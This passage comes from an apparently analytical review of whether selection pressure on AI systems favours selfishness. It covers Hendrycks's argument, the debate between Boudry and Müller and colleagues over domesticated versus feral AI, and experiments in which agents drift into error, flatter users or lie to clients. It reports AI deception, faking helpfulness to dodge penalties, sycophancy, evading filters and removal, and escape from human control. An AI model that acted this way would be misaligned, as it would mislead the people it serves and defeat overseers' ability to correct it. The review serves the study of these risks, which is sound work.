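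One of their examples has a shock in 5 percent of generations. In an ordinary generation, a self-directed instance leaves 2 copies and a helpful one leaves 1.8. In a shock, a helpful instance leaves 1 copy because people restore it, and a self-directed one leaves none. A purely self-directed lineage has the highest average, 1.9 copies per instance against 1.76 for a purely helpful lineage, but it dies out in the first shock. A lineage in which half the instances help leaves 1.9 copies per instance in ordinary generations and 0.5 in a shock. Over many generations it grows by a factor of about 1.78 per generation, compared with 1.75 for the purely helpful lineage, and no other mix does better. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) finds a similar danger for agents that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. A lineage that always chooses the task disappears the first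 time its environment rewards following the rule.

The best share of helpful behaviour depends on how accurately people aim their help. Let p be the chance of a shock and s the accuracy, so that people restore helpful instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. Let h be a lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. If people give no rewards in ordinary times, selection favours a helpful share of

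p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

with any result below zero counting as zero and any result above one as one. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The rest is protection that a lineage gets without being helpful, either because people restore the wrong instances or because the lineage can restore itself. Helpful behaviour disappears altogether unless accuracy exceeds

s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

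With a 2 percent chance of a shock and a 10 percent cost of helping, the threshold is about 85.5 percent for a lineage that cannot restore itself. The formula gives these shares of helpful behaviour:

| Accuracy of human help | Lineage cannot restore itself | Lineage has a tenth of human restoring capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

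Even perfect accuracy produces help only a fifth of the time, because shocks are rare relative to the burden of guarding against them. Once a lineage's own restoring capacity reaches about a fifth of what people provide, no level of accuracy sustains any helpful behaviour. A lineage could reach that point by investing in its own repair, or just by growing, if a fixed amount of human help is divided among more instances.

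If people give helpful instances enough extra resources in ordinary times to make up for the resources they lose by helping, selection favours full helpfulness however rare the shocks are. Suppose helping reduces an instance's output by 10 percent. A reward worth 10 percent of normal output is then enough if people identify helpful instances with perfect accuracy, and at 90 percent accuracy the reward must be 12.5 percent. Cowen's customers, who recommend the systems that please them, provide a reward of this kind, though what pleases customers may not benefit people in general.

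Punishment is harder to get right. Lo and Zhao consider people who reduce the copying of any instance they judge to be self-directed, and who misjudge 10 percent of the time. Real helpfulness reduces an instance's copies by 10 percent, faking it by 15 percent and escaping human control by 20 percent. Self-directed instances do best if the penalty removes less than about 12 percent of copies, and really helpful instances do best if it removes between about 12 and 56 percent. Above that, fakers do best, because people sometimes penalise helpful instances by mistake but never penalise successful fakers.

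If people select for helpfulness with such penalties, it can fade once the penalties end. Suppose people then treat all instances alike, helping reduces an instance's fitness by 5 percent per AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. Over that human generation, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed instances falls to about 8 percent of its earlier value. Continued favour from people would prevent this, but checking which systems deserve it takes effort, and everyone benefits from the checking whether or not they do any. Lo and Zhao show that if the benefits are shared equally, people who check decline relative to those who leave it to others.

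### Which conclusions rest on guesses

The replicator equation involves only simple arithmetic, but nobody has measured its inputs for power-gathering agents in real markets. Depending on those inputs, which include the length of a generation, such agents could take three months or most of a century to spread. Similarly, the breeder's equation cannot show whether price competition would make agents more or less dangerous without estimates of G, the matrix of heritable variances and covariances, for traits such as honesty, cost and resistance to removal.

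Harris's conclusions about deception depend on how much computing a deceptive system can gain by misleading its evaluators and how much capability it gives up to do so. The programs in his model do not communicate, respond to human behaviour or adjust their designs to their rivals' actions. Harris calls the model extremely simplified, and strategic systems could behave very differently.

The accuracy threshold in the second paper depends on failures that wipe out every AI instance that people do not restore, and Lo and Zhao say they lack data on such failures. When a commercial model goes down today, the company usually restarts it for everyone, whether or not each instance had been helpful. Lo and Zhao also assume that instances of a lineage choose their behaviour independently. If the instances all act alike, as copies with the same weights and instructions might, a mixture of behaviours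 no longer protects the lineage, and selection favours either full helpfulness or none.

Even if some helpful behaviour survives, it may not be enough to sustain people as AI becomes more abundant. Lo and Zhao tested this with 400,000 combinations of settings drawn from ranges they chose themselves, assuming that AI could not restore itself and that people gave no ordinary rewards. Selection produced enough helpful behaviour to sustain people in only 2.4 percent of the combinations. The figure rose to 99.7 percent when they together made shocks more frequent, human judgement more accurate, helping less burdensome and the amount of help people needed smaller. Neither figure is a forecast, because the ranges are illustrative. Adding ordinary rewards had the largest effect of any single change. A reward worth 20 percent of an instance's normal output raised the figure from 2.4 to 36.4 percent.

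## Does human control over which AI systems survive make them tame?

The main objection to Hendrycks is that people already reward AI systems for being helpful, as they can in Lo and Zhao's model. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that developers, customers and regulators decide which AI systems survive, and that this selection produces systems more like spaniels than wolves.

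### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But they think Hendrycks concludes too much from this, because very different processes also meet those conditions. To sort these processes, they use the "Darwinian space" from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. This is a kind of graph of evolving populations in which each axis measures one way a population can resemble a textbook case of natural selection. Textbook cases cluster in one region, and marginal cases lie at various distances from it.

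One axis is how accurate the copying is. Another is how smoothly fitness changes with design, since evolution by small steps works badly if most small changes ruin the organism. Godfrey-Smith also considers how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck, and whether a population has specialised reproductive cells, such as eggs and sperm. Slime moulds count as marginal because they have no clear division of this kind. Empires are also marginal, because they can outgrow their rivals but leave no clear offspring, and so are most computer viruses, because they multiply without varying.

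AI development differs from biological evolution in several ways. In living things, much of the variation comes from copying errors, and cells repair so many of these errors that at most about one letter of DNA in ten billion changes per generation. Hendrycks leaves open whether variation in AI would come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers. Designers who understand even part of a system can predict which changes might help, so they can advance in large leaps, as aircraft engineers did using aerodynamics.

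Companies also copy features from their rivals, and open-source releases make this easier. Boudry and Friederich think such borrowing weakens natural selection because it mixes lines of descent. But borrowing may not protect anyone, since a trait that made agents hard to replace could also spread this way, reaching every competing product within months.

Their argument depends most on foresight. People can direct evolution by choosing which variants to try and which to keep, and the second choice has the larger effect. A breeder who waits for random mutations still gets the kind of animal they want. Lewontin's conditions cover neither choice. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but argue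 that it greatly affects what evolves. On their reading, Hendrycks shows that AI meets the broad definition of natural selection and then draws conclusions that follow only for undirected selection.

### Dogs, airliners and reactors

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders. "Man selects only for his own good," he wrote, whereas nature selects for the good of the creature. Human selection can change temperament, as it has in dogs. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, so gentleness raises a dog's fitness. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result.

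Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, most house cats are only partly domesticated, because they choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems easily meet the test, since people decide which models to build, approve and release. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, which would put those systems at a reproductive disadvantage.

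Boudry and Friederich claim only that AI systems will reflect the wishes of whoever selects them, so a drive to dominate should not appear by default. The systems could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill, which would make them fully domesticated and very dangerous.

Hendrycks would answer that competition leaves the people selecting AI systems too little choice. Boudry and Friederich reply with two risky technologies that became safer despite competition. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and airlines suffer when they neglect it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources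 per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that the race to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

These cases are enough for Boudry and Friederich to rebut the claim that competition always makes a technology more dangerous, but they are weaker evidence about AI. An air crash is public within hours, and everyone can see which airline was flying the plane. When a business slowly becomes unable to do without its AI agents, no single event reveals the problem. Nuclear power is also a poor test of competition, because many reactors have belonged to state companies or regulated monopolies.

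Reactor engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, and design against each one, but general-purpose AI has too many uses for such a list to be complete. Boudry and Friederich respond that more uses also mean more tests and rules. They argue that each of these is a selection pressure set by people with some foresight, and that none has any obvious tendency to favour selfishness.

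The other difference is that engineers cannot see how deep learning systems reach their results. The paper points out that breeders worked for millennia without knowing anything about genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong as a result, and some new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but breeders still did the choosing. This is a good answer to the idea that opacity makes selection undirected. The potatoes are also an example of what Hendrycks fears, because growers got poison they had not selected for along with the traits they wanted.

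Boudry and Friederich attach an explicit condition to their reassurance. They would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. Boudry and Friederich cannot rule out that someone will set up such a contest deliberately, or that human error will release AI systems into one.

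They also consider AI systems that escape human control and then plan their own successors. They see no reason to think this would favour selfishness, because the systems would select with foresight. If they are right, natural selection would not be the cause of any harm, but people would be no safer. Once AI systems choose which AI systems to copy, the preferences of human breeders no longer shape the result, so the comparison with dogs fails.

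### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 20 April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Szathmáry wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* with the biologist John Maynard Smith. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprinted, defines evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution".

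They think the arrival of such systems may be a more critical milestone than human-level intelligence, because an organism can harm or manipulate one cleverer than itself. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals far more complex than itself, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The institute adds that AI systems and people use the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually take some that people need.

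The three agree with Boudry and Friederich that the situation changes completely when people lose control of copying. They report that undirected selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple digital systems. One of their examples is Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and parasites of those parasites both evolved there.

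Unlike Boudry and Friederich, they think human-directed selection is dangerous too. Farmers bred animals and plants for fur colour, milk taste or corn stalk size, none of which affects whether people can control the organism. AI developers are selecting for cognitive capacity. Superior cognition allows people to control other animals, so each successful generation of AI narrows the cognitive gap that human control depends on.

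Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that intelligence does not come with a wish to dominate. Programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass the best grandmasters but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Quillette also published the essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

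The chess example partly supports his argument. Ability and inclination are separate, and Müller and his co-authors need both for their conclusion. But chess skill is useless outside the game, whereas developers select language-model agents for their ability to write software, operate computers and work for long periods without help. A system would use the same abilities to get round its controls, so the gap in ability is probably closing.

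The claim about inclination is harder to defend, and the list of fur, milk and corn omits an important case. Breeders selected dogs for temperament, which affects control directly, and AI developers likewise train models to follow instructions while making them more capable. Whether control lasts depends on how capability and obedience vary together, which is G₁₂ in the breeder's equation. If more capable systems tend to be less obedient, obedience will decline unless developers reward it too, as with cost and careful checking. Neither side has an estimate of G₁₂.

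### One breeder or many

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that Boudry and Friederich assume that a central authority controls copying. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than farming.

Boudry answers that farming never had a central authority either. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the decisions of thousands of people, many of whom did not think they were breeding anything. He adds that having many breeders with different tastes makes AI less likely to converge on one type, selfish or otherwise, just as it led to many kinds of dogs.

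He is right that selection by many people differs from undirected selection. The argument from diversity is weaker, because it covers only the traits on which the selectors differ. Buyers who want very different things from their agents may still all tend to keep the ones that would be hard to replace, and that trait would then spread among all of their agents. Dog breeders also had physical possession of their dogs, whereas a person who alters a published model can pass the new version to strangers and never learn what they do with it.

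The two sides also disagree about selectors who want something harmful. Critics say that even if a company selects for docility, social platforms may later select for engagement, spammers for agents that get past filters, and attackers for offensive ability. Selfish traits could then return. Boudry accepts that this may happen and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He argues that the harm still comes from human intentions, such as the wish for profit, and that calling the AI "selfish" only obscures who is responsible.

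Whether a person does the selecting matters for the law, since a government can fine a tobacco company but not a blind process. It matters less for what the agents become. A spammer who keeps whichever agents get past the filters is a breeder by Boudry's definition. After enough rounds, the agents will be good at getting past filters, including any that other people use to find and remove them, even if the spammer doesn't want them to evade removal.

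### Judging a system by what it does

The exchange moved to PNAS in July 2026, with a short commentary by Boudry and a reply. In the reply, Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", the biological term for an organism's visible traits and behaviour. Such testing can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that making a system more useful tends to make it less controllable, which raises the risk further.

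Suppose a system fails disastrously on one task in 10,000. An evaluator who runs 1,000 independent tests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. If customers then give the system a million tasks, they can expect about 100 disastrous failures.

Boudry grants that judging by behaviour carries some risk but says that every dog breeder before modern genetics relied on it too. The comparison works for a breed's common traits but less well for rare ones, because a dog with a hidden flaw can bite only the people near it, while a company may run thousands of copies of a model with the same hidden flaw at once.

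Boudry's evidence that domestication is working has the same limitation. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who found that competition has pushed AI companies towards better alignment (models behaving more as people intend), with newer models scoring higher on alignment tests. Boudry also observes that when a model appears to deceive people, its developer retrains it, so the behaviour lowers the model's fitness. Both points support his view that companies select against bad conduct they can see, but they provide little evidence about conduct that appears only outside the tests. The problem of rare failures would remain even if Boudry were right in the separate dispute over whether current models really deceive anyone.

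### When software does the selecting

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some research is gradually moving towards undirected selection. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It keeps an archive of language-model agents that write and repair programs. The system picks one agent from the archive, has a language model produce a new version of it, and runs that version on test problems to see whether it can do anything new and useful. Because the agents are made of code, an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at improving agents.

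Boudry argues that people are still breeding the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which are not evolving in the wild. Humans chose the two tests, SWE-bench (a set of software bugs to fix) and Polyglot (a collection of coding challenges). Success on them largely determines which agents become parents, and no agent reproduces outside the experiment. In a comparison that Boudry credits to the AI model Claude, the Darwin Gödel Machine is like a corn breeder, while Tierra is like a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

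Boudry is correct by the usual definition of domestication, but a corn breeder examines the plants directly. The researchers who built the Darwin Gödel Machine decided once what would count as success, and software then applied that decision to every generation. People still direct this selection, but only through a rule. If the rule misses a fault, such as an agent passing the tests by a shortcut, the fault can spread through many generations before anyone examines an agent. Dogs became tame because their owners could react to anything they did, including behaviour the owners had never thought to test.

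Classifying an experiment as either breeding or not may therefore be too crude. Rana and Singh find the contrast between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but think regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to determine when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls. One natural measure would be the number of generations between human inspections.

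### How near the danger is

*Evolvable AI* asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals over hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has been fully domesticated for its whole history. Any dangerous traits produced by natural selection would still have to evolve.

Müller and colleagues reply that he misread the comparison. They meant that scientists knew every conceivable route for a new animal disease to reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes before the pandemic. They accept that AI may be only at the first steps, but think its ability to copy itself already offers a way out of domestication.

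Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route to the pandemic, and expects feral AI to be just as hard to predict. His point about virology is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his confidence about AI. If nobody can foresee how AI systems might escape human control, the fact that no feral AI has evolved so far is weak evidence that the first one is far off.

He is less confident about this than the titles of his essays suggest. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he finds it plausible that self-copying AI is "bound to happen at some point", through an accident or a malicious release, and that people would find it very hard to eradicate. Most of his optimism rests on what he expects after an escape, which is a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones.

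### Is selection for pleasing people harmless?

Two other writers reach conclusions close to Boudry's by different arguments, and both see a danger in tameness itself. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, contrasts organisms with tools. A living thing constantly rebuilds itself and dies if it stops, so natural selection has given it an internal drive to keep going. A language model produces something other than itself, such as an answer, and people select it for how useful that output is. Heylighen concludes that AI has no reason to want power and that selection makes it submissive.

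Developers have automated much of this selection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the answers they preferred. Heylighen regards this as a faster form of the trial and error that eliminates inferior products in markets. This training also rewards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users and flattering them.

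The engineer Eric Drexler makes a related argument in *The Resource Frame*, published in his newsletter AI Prospects and revised in January 2026. He argues that selection in nature acts on whole organisms that must survive to reproduce, while selection in machine learning acts on a model's weights, architecture, training data and training methods. Developers keep whatever performs well on the tasks they care about, and the survival of an individual system is not among the goals. A single AI product may consist of dozens of models that software starts up for one job and then shuts down, which leaves no lasting individual for selection to make selfish.

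Drexler's account fits training better than what happens afterwards. Once a company offers an agent for sale, customers keep or drop it as a whole. An agent that stays in use longer has more chances to become the template for its successors. Whether an agent survives then affects which traits spread, even though nobody trained it to survive.

Drexler compares AI with domestic animals, which often lose the ability to live without people. Dairy cattle, for example, give far more milk than their wild ancestors did but need human care. The comparison supports the case for domestication, since an agent bred to please customers may be bad at surviving on a stranger's computer. But Drexler does not conclude that AI is safe. His main fear is that AI will evolve to please people, with catastrophic consequences for their judgement, their abilities and their control over their own lives. Social media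 algorithms already do something like this by holding people's attention, as their owners selected them to do, while causing addiction and polarisation.

Heylighen's more personal example is a chatbot that agrees with everything, which may confirm the beliefs of someone who is losing touch with reality. Some users have become psychotic or taken their own lives after chatbots encouraged such thinking, though no company intended to sell a chatbot that would do this.

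Sycophancy can spread in two ways. If users give high ratings because flattery feels good, selection favors flattery directly, much as it favors deception in Harris's model even though no evaluator wants deception. If users reward only warmth and confidence, flattery may spread as a correlated trait because the same models tend to have all three. Better-informed raters would help in the first case, but in the second, developers would have to find a way to separate flattery from the traits that people want.

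A system that pleases people can also become hard to remove. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raise this possibility by asking who controlled whom when people bred cannabis for more of its active ingredient. Boudry finds such language redundant because it only redescribes the familiar problem of addiction. He may be right about the language, but people do defend what they are attached to, as the family in Hendrycks's example would defend a chatbot that imitates a dead relative. If users also lose the skills to do the work themselves or check it, even a thoroughly tame system could become impossible to remove from its role.

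That would be dominance without any feral AI, though for a long time people would still be able to stop it. A sycophantic system does not resist replacement, and a company that notices the harm can retrain its model, as developers do with other unwanted behaviour. The danger is greatest when the harm builds up slowly and the people harmed are the satisfied customers who decide which systems survive.

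### Who controls copying, and for how long

Boudry and his critics both want to prevent undirected selection among AI agents, but they disagree about how complete human control must be. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think it must be centralised and absolute, because any gap will favour the systems best able to evade control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks that many separate breeders with imperfect control have kept AI tame so far and can continue to, even after some agents escape.

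Under both views, the outcome depends on who decides which systems get copied. At present people make nearly all of these decisions, directly or through tests they have written. Boudry expects this to remain true of most AI systems for the foreseeable future, and expects defenders to contain the rest. His critics think that easy copying, published weights and more capable agents could soon change this, and that a few agents outside human control might multiply.

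## What has selection done to language-model agents in experiments?

Boudry and his critics argue mostly by analogy with dogs, crops and viruses, but a few experiments now put language-model agents under competitive pressure. Behaviour changes in these experiments, sometimes for the worse, and this can happen through selection between agents or adaptation within one agent. Selection changes the population because some agents disappear and others leave copies, while each agent stays the same. Adaptation occurs when training alters a single model or an agent rewrites its own instructions. An agent that rewrites its own instructions may work out that lying helps it, which is closer to Carlsmith's argument about planning than to natural selection.

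### An arithmetic market

The cleanest test of selection between agents is a simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues described in October 2026. Each run had 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one version of the market, they paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for errors but one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

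When an agent's balance fell below zero, the software removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation" to make a replacement. The rewrite request mentioned neither money nor accuracy. All the prompts descended from one plain original, which told the agent that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a number.

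Both markets were harsh. Three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a new agent in the market with fines, and the first agents were wrong 63 percent of the time. In the market that charged for tokens, a typical early agent lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition that had no money in it:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
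|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The market that charged for tokens rewarded agents for short answers, not for wrong ones. But the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so agents had to do their working in the text they paid for. Agents that wrote less got more sums wrong, so accuracy fell as a correlated trait, as the breeder's equation describes. Late prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations".

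The agents could not have planned this, because they did not know the payment rules or that they could go bankrupt, got no feedback on their answers, and remembered nothing between rounds. Claude had no such information either when it rewrote the prompts. Over 25 rounds, the population got worse at something people value while every member carried on as before, a pattern that Hendrycks and Bostrom could only illustrate with stories.

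The rewriting might have changed the agents even without selection. If Claude tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them, accuracy will rise whichever agents the software copies. To test for this, the experiment included a neutral condition in which the software removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also chosen at random. Accuracy still rose to 67 percent. The rise was not statistically significant after a correction for the paper's 12 comparisons, but there were only ten runs, and Pilgrim and colleagues accept that the rewriting may have favoured more elaborate prompts.

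Some of the improvement in the market with fines might therefore have happened anyway. The final gap between 94 and 67 percent was only narrowly significant. The fall to 10 percent is the stronger result, because selection had to overcome any drift in the other direction. The family trees support this, since in eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the last round descended from the same one of the original 20 agents, which never happened in the neutral runs.

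However, the market was unusual because it paid for any number, right or wrong. A real customer whose accounts were wrong nine times in ten would soon find another supplier. The result applies best to work that nobody checks, and Pilgrim and colleagues say such work exists. They used one model and one task, and they adjusted some settings in a pilot. Boudry could also call this process breeding, as he does with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

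Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to the selfish ones in Hendrycks's argument, though the resemblance is loose. The agents kept more of their money by doing less, but they could not spend it on anything, and they were no harder to switch off at the end than at the beginning.

### What users copy from each other

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* studies imitation among users. Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote 9,216 strategies for simple games and turned them into code. Half the requests used words such as "altruistic" to ask for a strategy with a collective attitude, and half asked for a selfish one.

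In the first game, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with two units instead of one. But a player who contributes gets back only half of that unit in a group of four, and about 3 percent of it in a group of 64. In the second game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute. In the third, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, which regrows only if they leave enough of it.

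The 512 simulated users played in groups and then compared results. Each user looked at one other user, chosen at random, and either copied that user's model and attitude or kept their own. Success affected this decision only slightly. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer who was ahead by a tenth of the possible range 52.5 percent of the time. Over 2,000 generations, this small bias was enough to transform the population:

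| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Contribution threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare here is the players' total payoff, scaled from 0 percent (the worst possible total) to 100 percent (the best). In the large groups, selfish strategies took over in all three games and everyone did badly. GPT's selfish strategies spread especially widely, ending up with 65 percent of users in the first game and 80 percent in the second.

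Cooperation survived better in small groups, probably because a group of four sometimes consists entirely of cooperators by chance and earns so much that other users copy its members. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of cooperators. Strategies labelled selfish were not always ruinous, and Gemini's harvested the shared stock with restraint in groups of four. When the researchers made users more sensitive to success, more of them chose Gemini, and welfare in that game rose even though fewer users had the collective attitude.

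The experiment selects among a fixed set of strategies, and the models do not learn. The researchers had asked for selfish strategies, so the experiment shows which existing types spread but cannot show selfishness arising where there was none. It does weaken Boudry's argument that having many separate breeders is reassuring, because hundreds of users each choose what works for them and together breed a population that serves nobody well. Real users would have more ways to prevent this, since they can talk, build reputations and make rules, which the simulated users could not do.

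In an older experiment, selection sometimes increased cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game where one player gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors could see how recipients had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o, and did not grow reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

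Early donations seem to have affected whether the Claude runs succeeded. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of their resources in the three successful runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the two failed ones. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend resources to punish other players, the Claude agents became richer on average, while the Gemini agents punished so often that they became much poorer.

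The experiment had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much selection contributed. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. Claude may write a more generous strategy each time it revises one, and Vallinder and Hughes say they did not rule this out. The agents also knew the rules, including that the richer half would survive. The growth in cooperation therefore reflects both selection between agents and deliberate choices by the newcomers. All three models are now well out of date, but the experiment still shows that the same survival rules had different effects on different models.

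Vallinder and Hughes also describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which language-model agents ran restaurants in a virtual town and competed for customers. Competition improved the quality of what the restaurants sold. Their customers could judge the product, whereas the buyers in the arithmetic market paid for any answer.

### Models that learn to mislead

Companies can also tune a single model to win customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. The model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to produce messages like the winner. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message.

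The trained models usually won more often and misled more often, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5 percent of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a detail absent from the product description. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm that El and Zou measured.

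Some of the increases were small. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results these figures come from different training methods. In the only case where deception decreased, Llama's social media posts became more popular while the share with disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. The gains in popularity also extended beyond the simulated audience. When people compared Llama's product descriptions from before and after training, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases.

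Each model adapted through training on winning messages, and no population of agents competed to survive. This adaptation still needed no planning, because training strengthens whatever won, and the model does not have to work out that false claims help it win. El and Zou did not test whether audiences liked the false claims themselves or a vivid style that tends to come with them, so the same uncertainty applies here as with sycophancy.

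Training can also make good conduct last. In *Alignment by Socialization*, a learner that had spent longer being rewarded for following rules of conduct took proportionally longer to stop following them once only task success was rewarded. This effect was weaker if the learner forgot older experience. The result comes from a mathematical model, with supporting experiments on small neural networks, and may not carry over to commercial language models.

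Agents can also adapt far more deliberately, by rewriting their own instructions. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and limits, and a client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. In a version of the experiment that gave no explicit permission to lie, GPT-5, one of six models tested, raised its win rate from 6 to 48 percent with a single rewrite, while the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64 to 78 percent.

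Competition made the models' deception more frequent and more effective, but they had been dishonest from the start, telling at least one lie in 84 percent or more of their sessions. The abstract calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one so successful in a population that rare alternatives cannot displace it. The experiment had no such population, and each agent rewrote its instructions only once.

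Steering the agents towards honesty had mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract with this guidance, but agents still deceived the client in about 40 percent of their turns, and Gemini made more false claims per session than agents without the guidance. Strategies built on deception also transferred better to new scenarios. Qwen's deceptive strategy won in all nine, while its honesty-guided strategy won in about two-thirds.

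Planning was central to these results. Gemini's notes showed it choosing to deceive in 80 percent of turns when it had no guidance for or against deception. Ying and colleagues thus found evidence that capable agents under competition may decide to lie after reasoning about it. This is a serious problem, but it differs from harmful traits spreading without anyone intending it.

### Gathering resources and spreading

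No experiment has shown language-model agents evolving a tendency to gather resources or to spread in an open environment. Agents do both in simulated worlds. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents collected energy and reproduced without being given survival as a goal. But the researchers attribute this to the models' training text, which is full of accounts of living things trying to survive, rather than to selection in the simulation.

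In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents have limited energy and lifespans, exchange messages and build objects that others can use. One agent said it was taking energy "in self-defense" after another agent had tried to do the same. This behaviour may not come from selection, because a language model trained on many stories about scarcity could produce it on the first day. To credit selection, an experimenter would have to show that the behaviour is more common in later generations than in earlier ones, and more common than in a neutral world without selection.

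In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed 16 agents on a grid where they had to find food each turn or die. They completed 11 or 12 trades when food needs were low, 29 when needs were moderate and 8 when they were severe. In another version, where survival was easy and agents competed to reproduce, they made no attacks, compared with 76 in a survival game with the same food needs. This is encouraging, but Pasichnyk ran nearly every setting only once, and the reproductive version also had a smaller grid and fewer turns. Offspring inherited attributes such as strength and speed, but the same model made every agent's decisions, so the differences mostly show how one model responds to different circumstances rather than the effects of selection.

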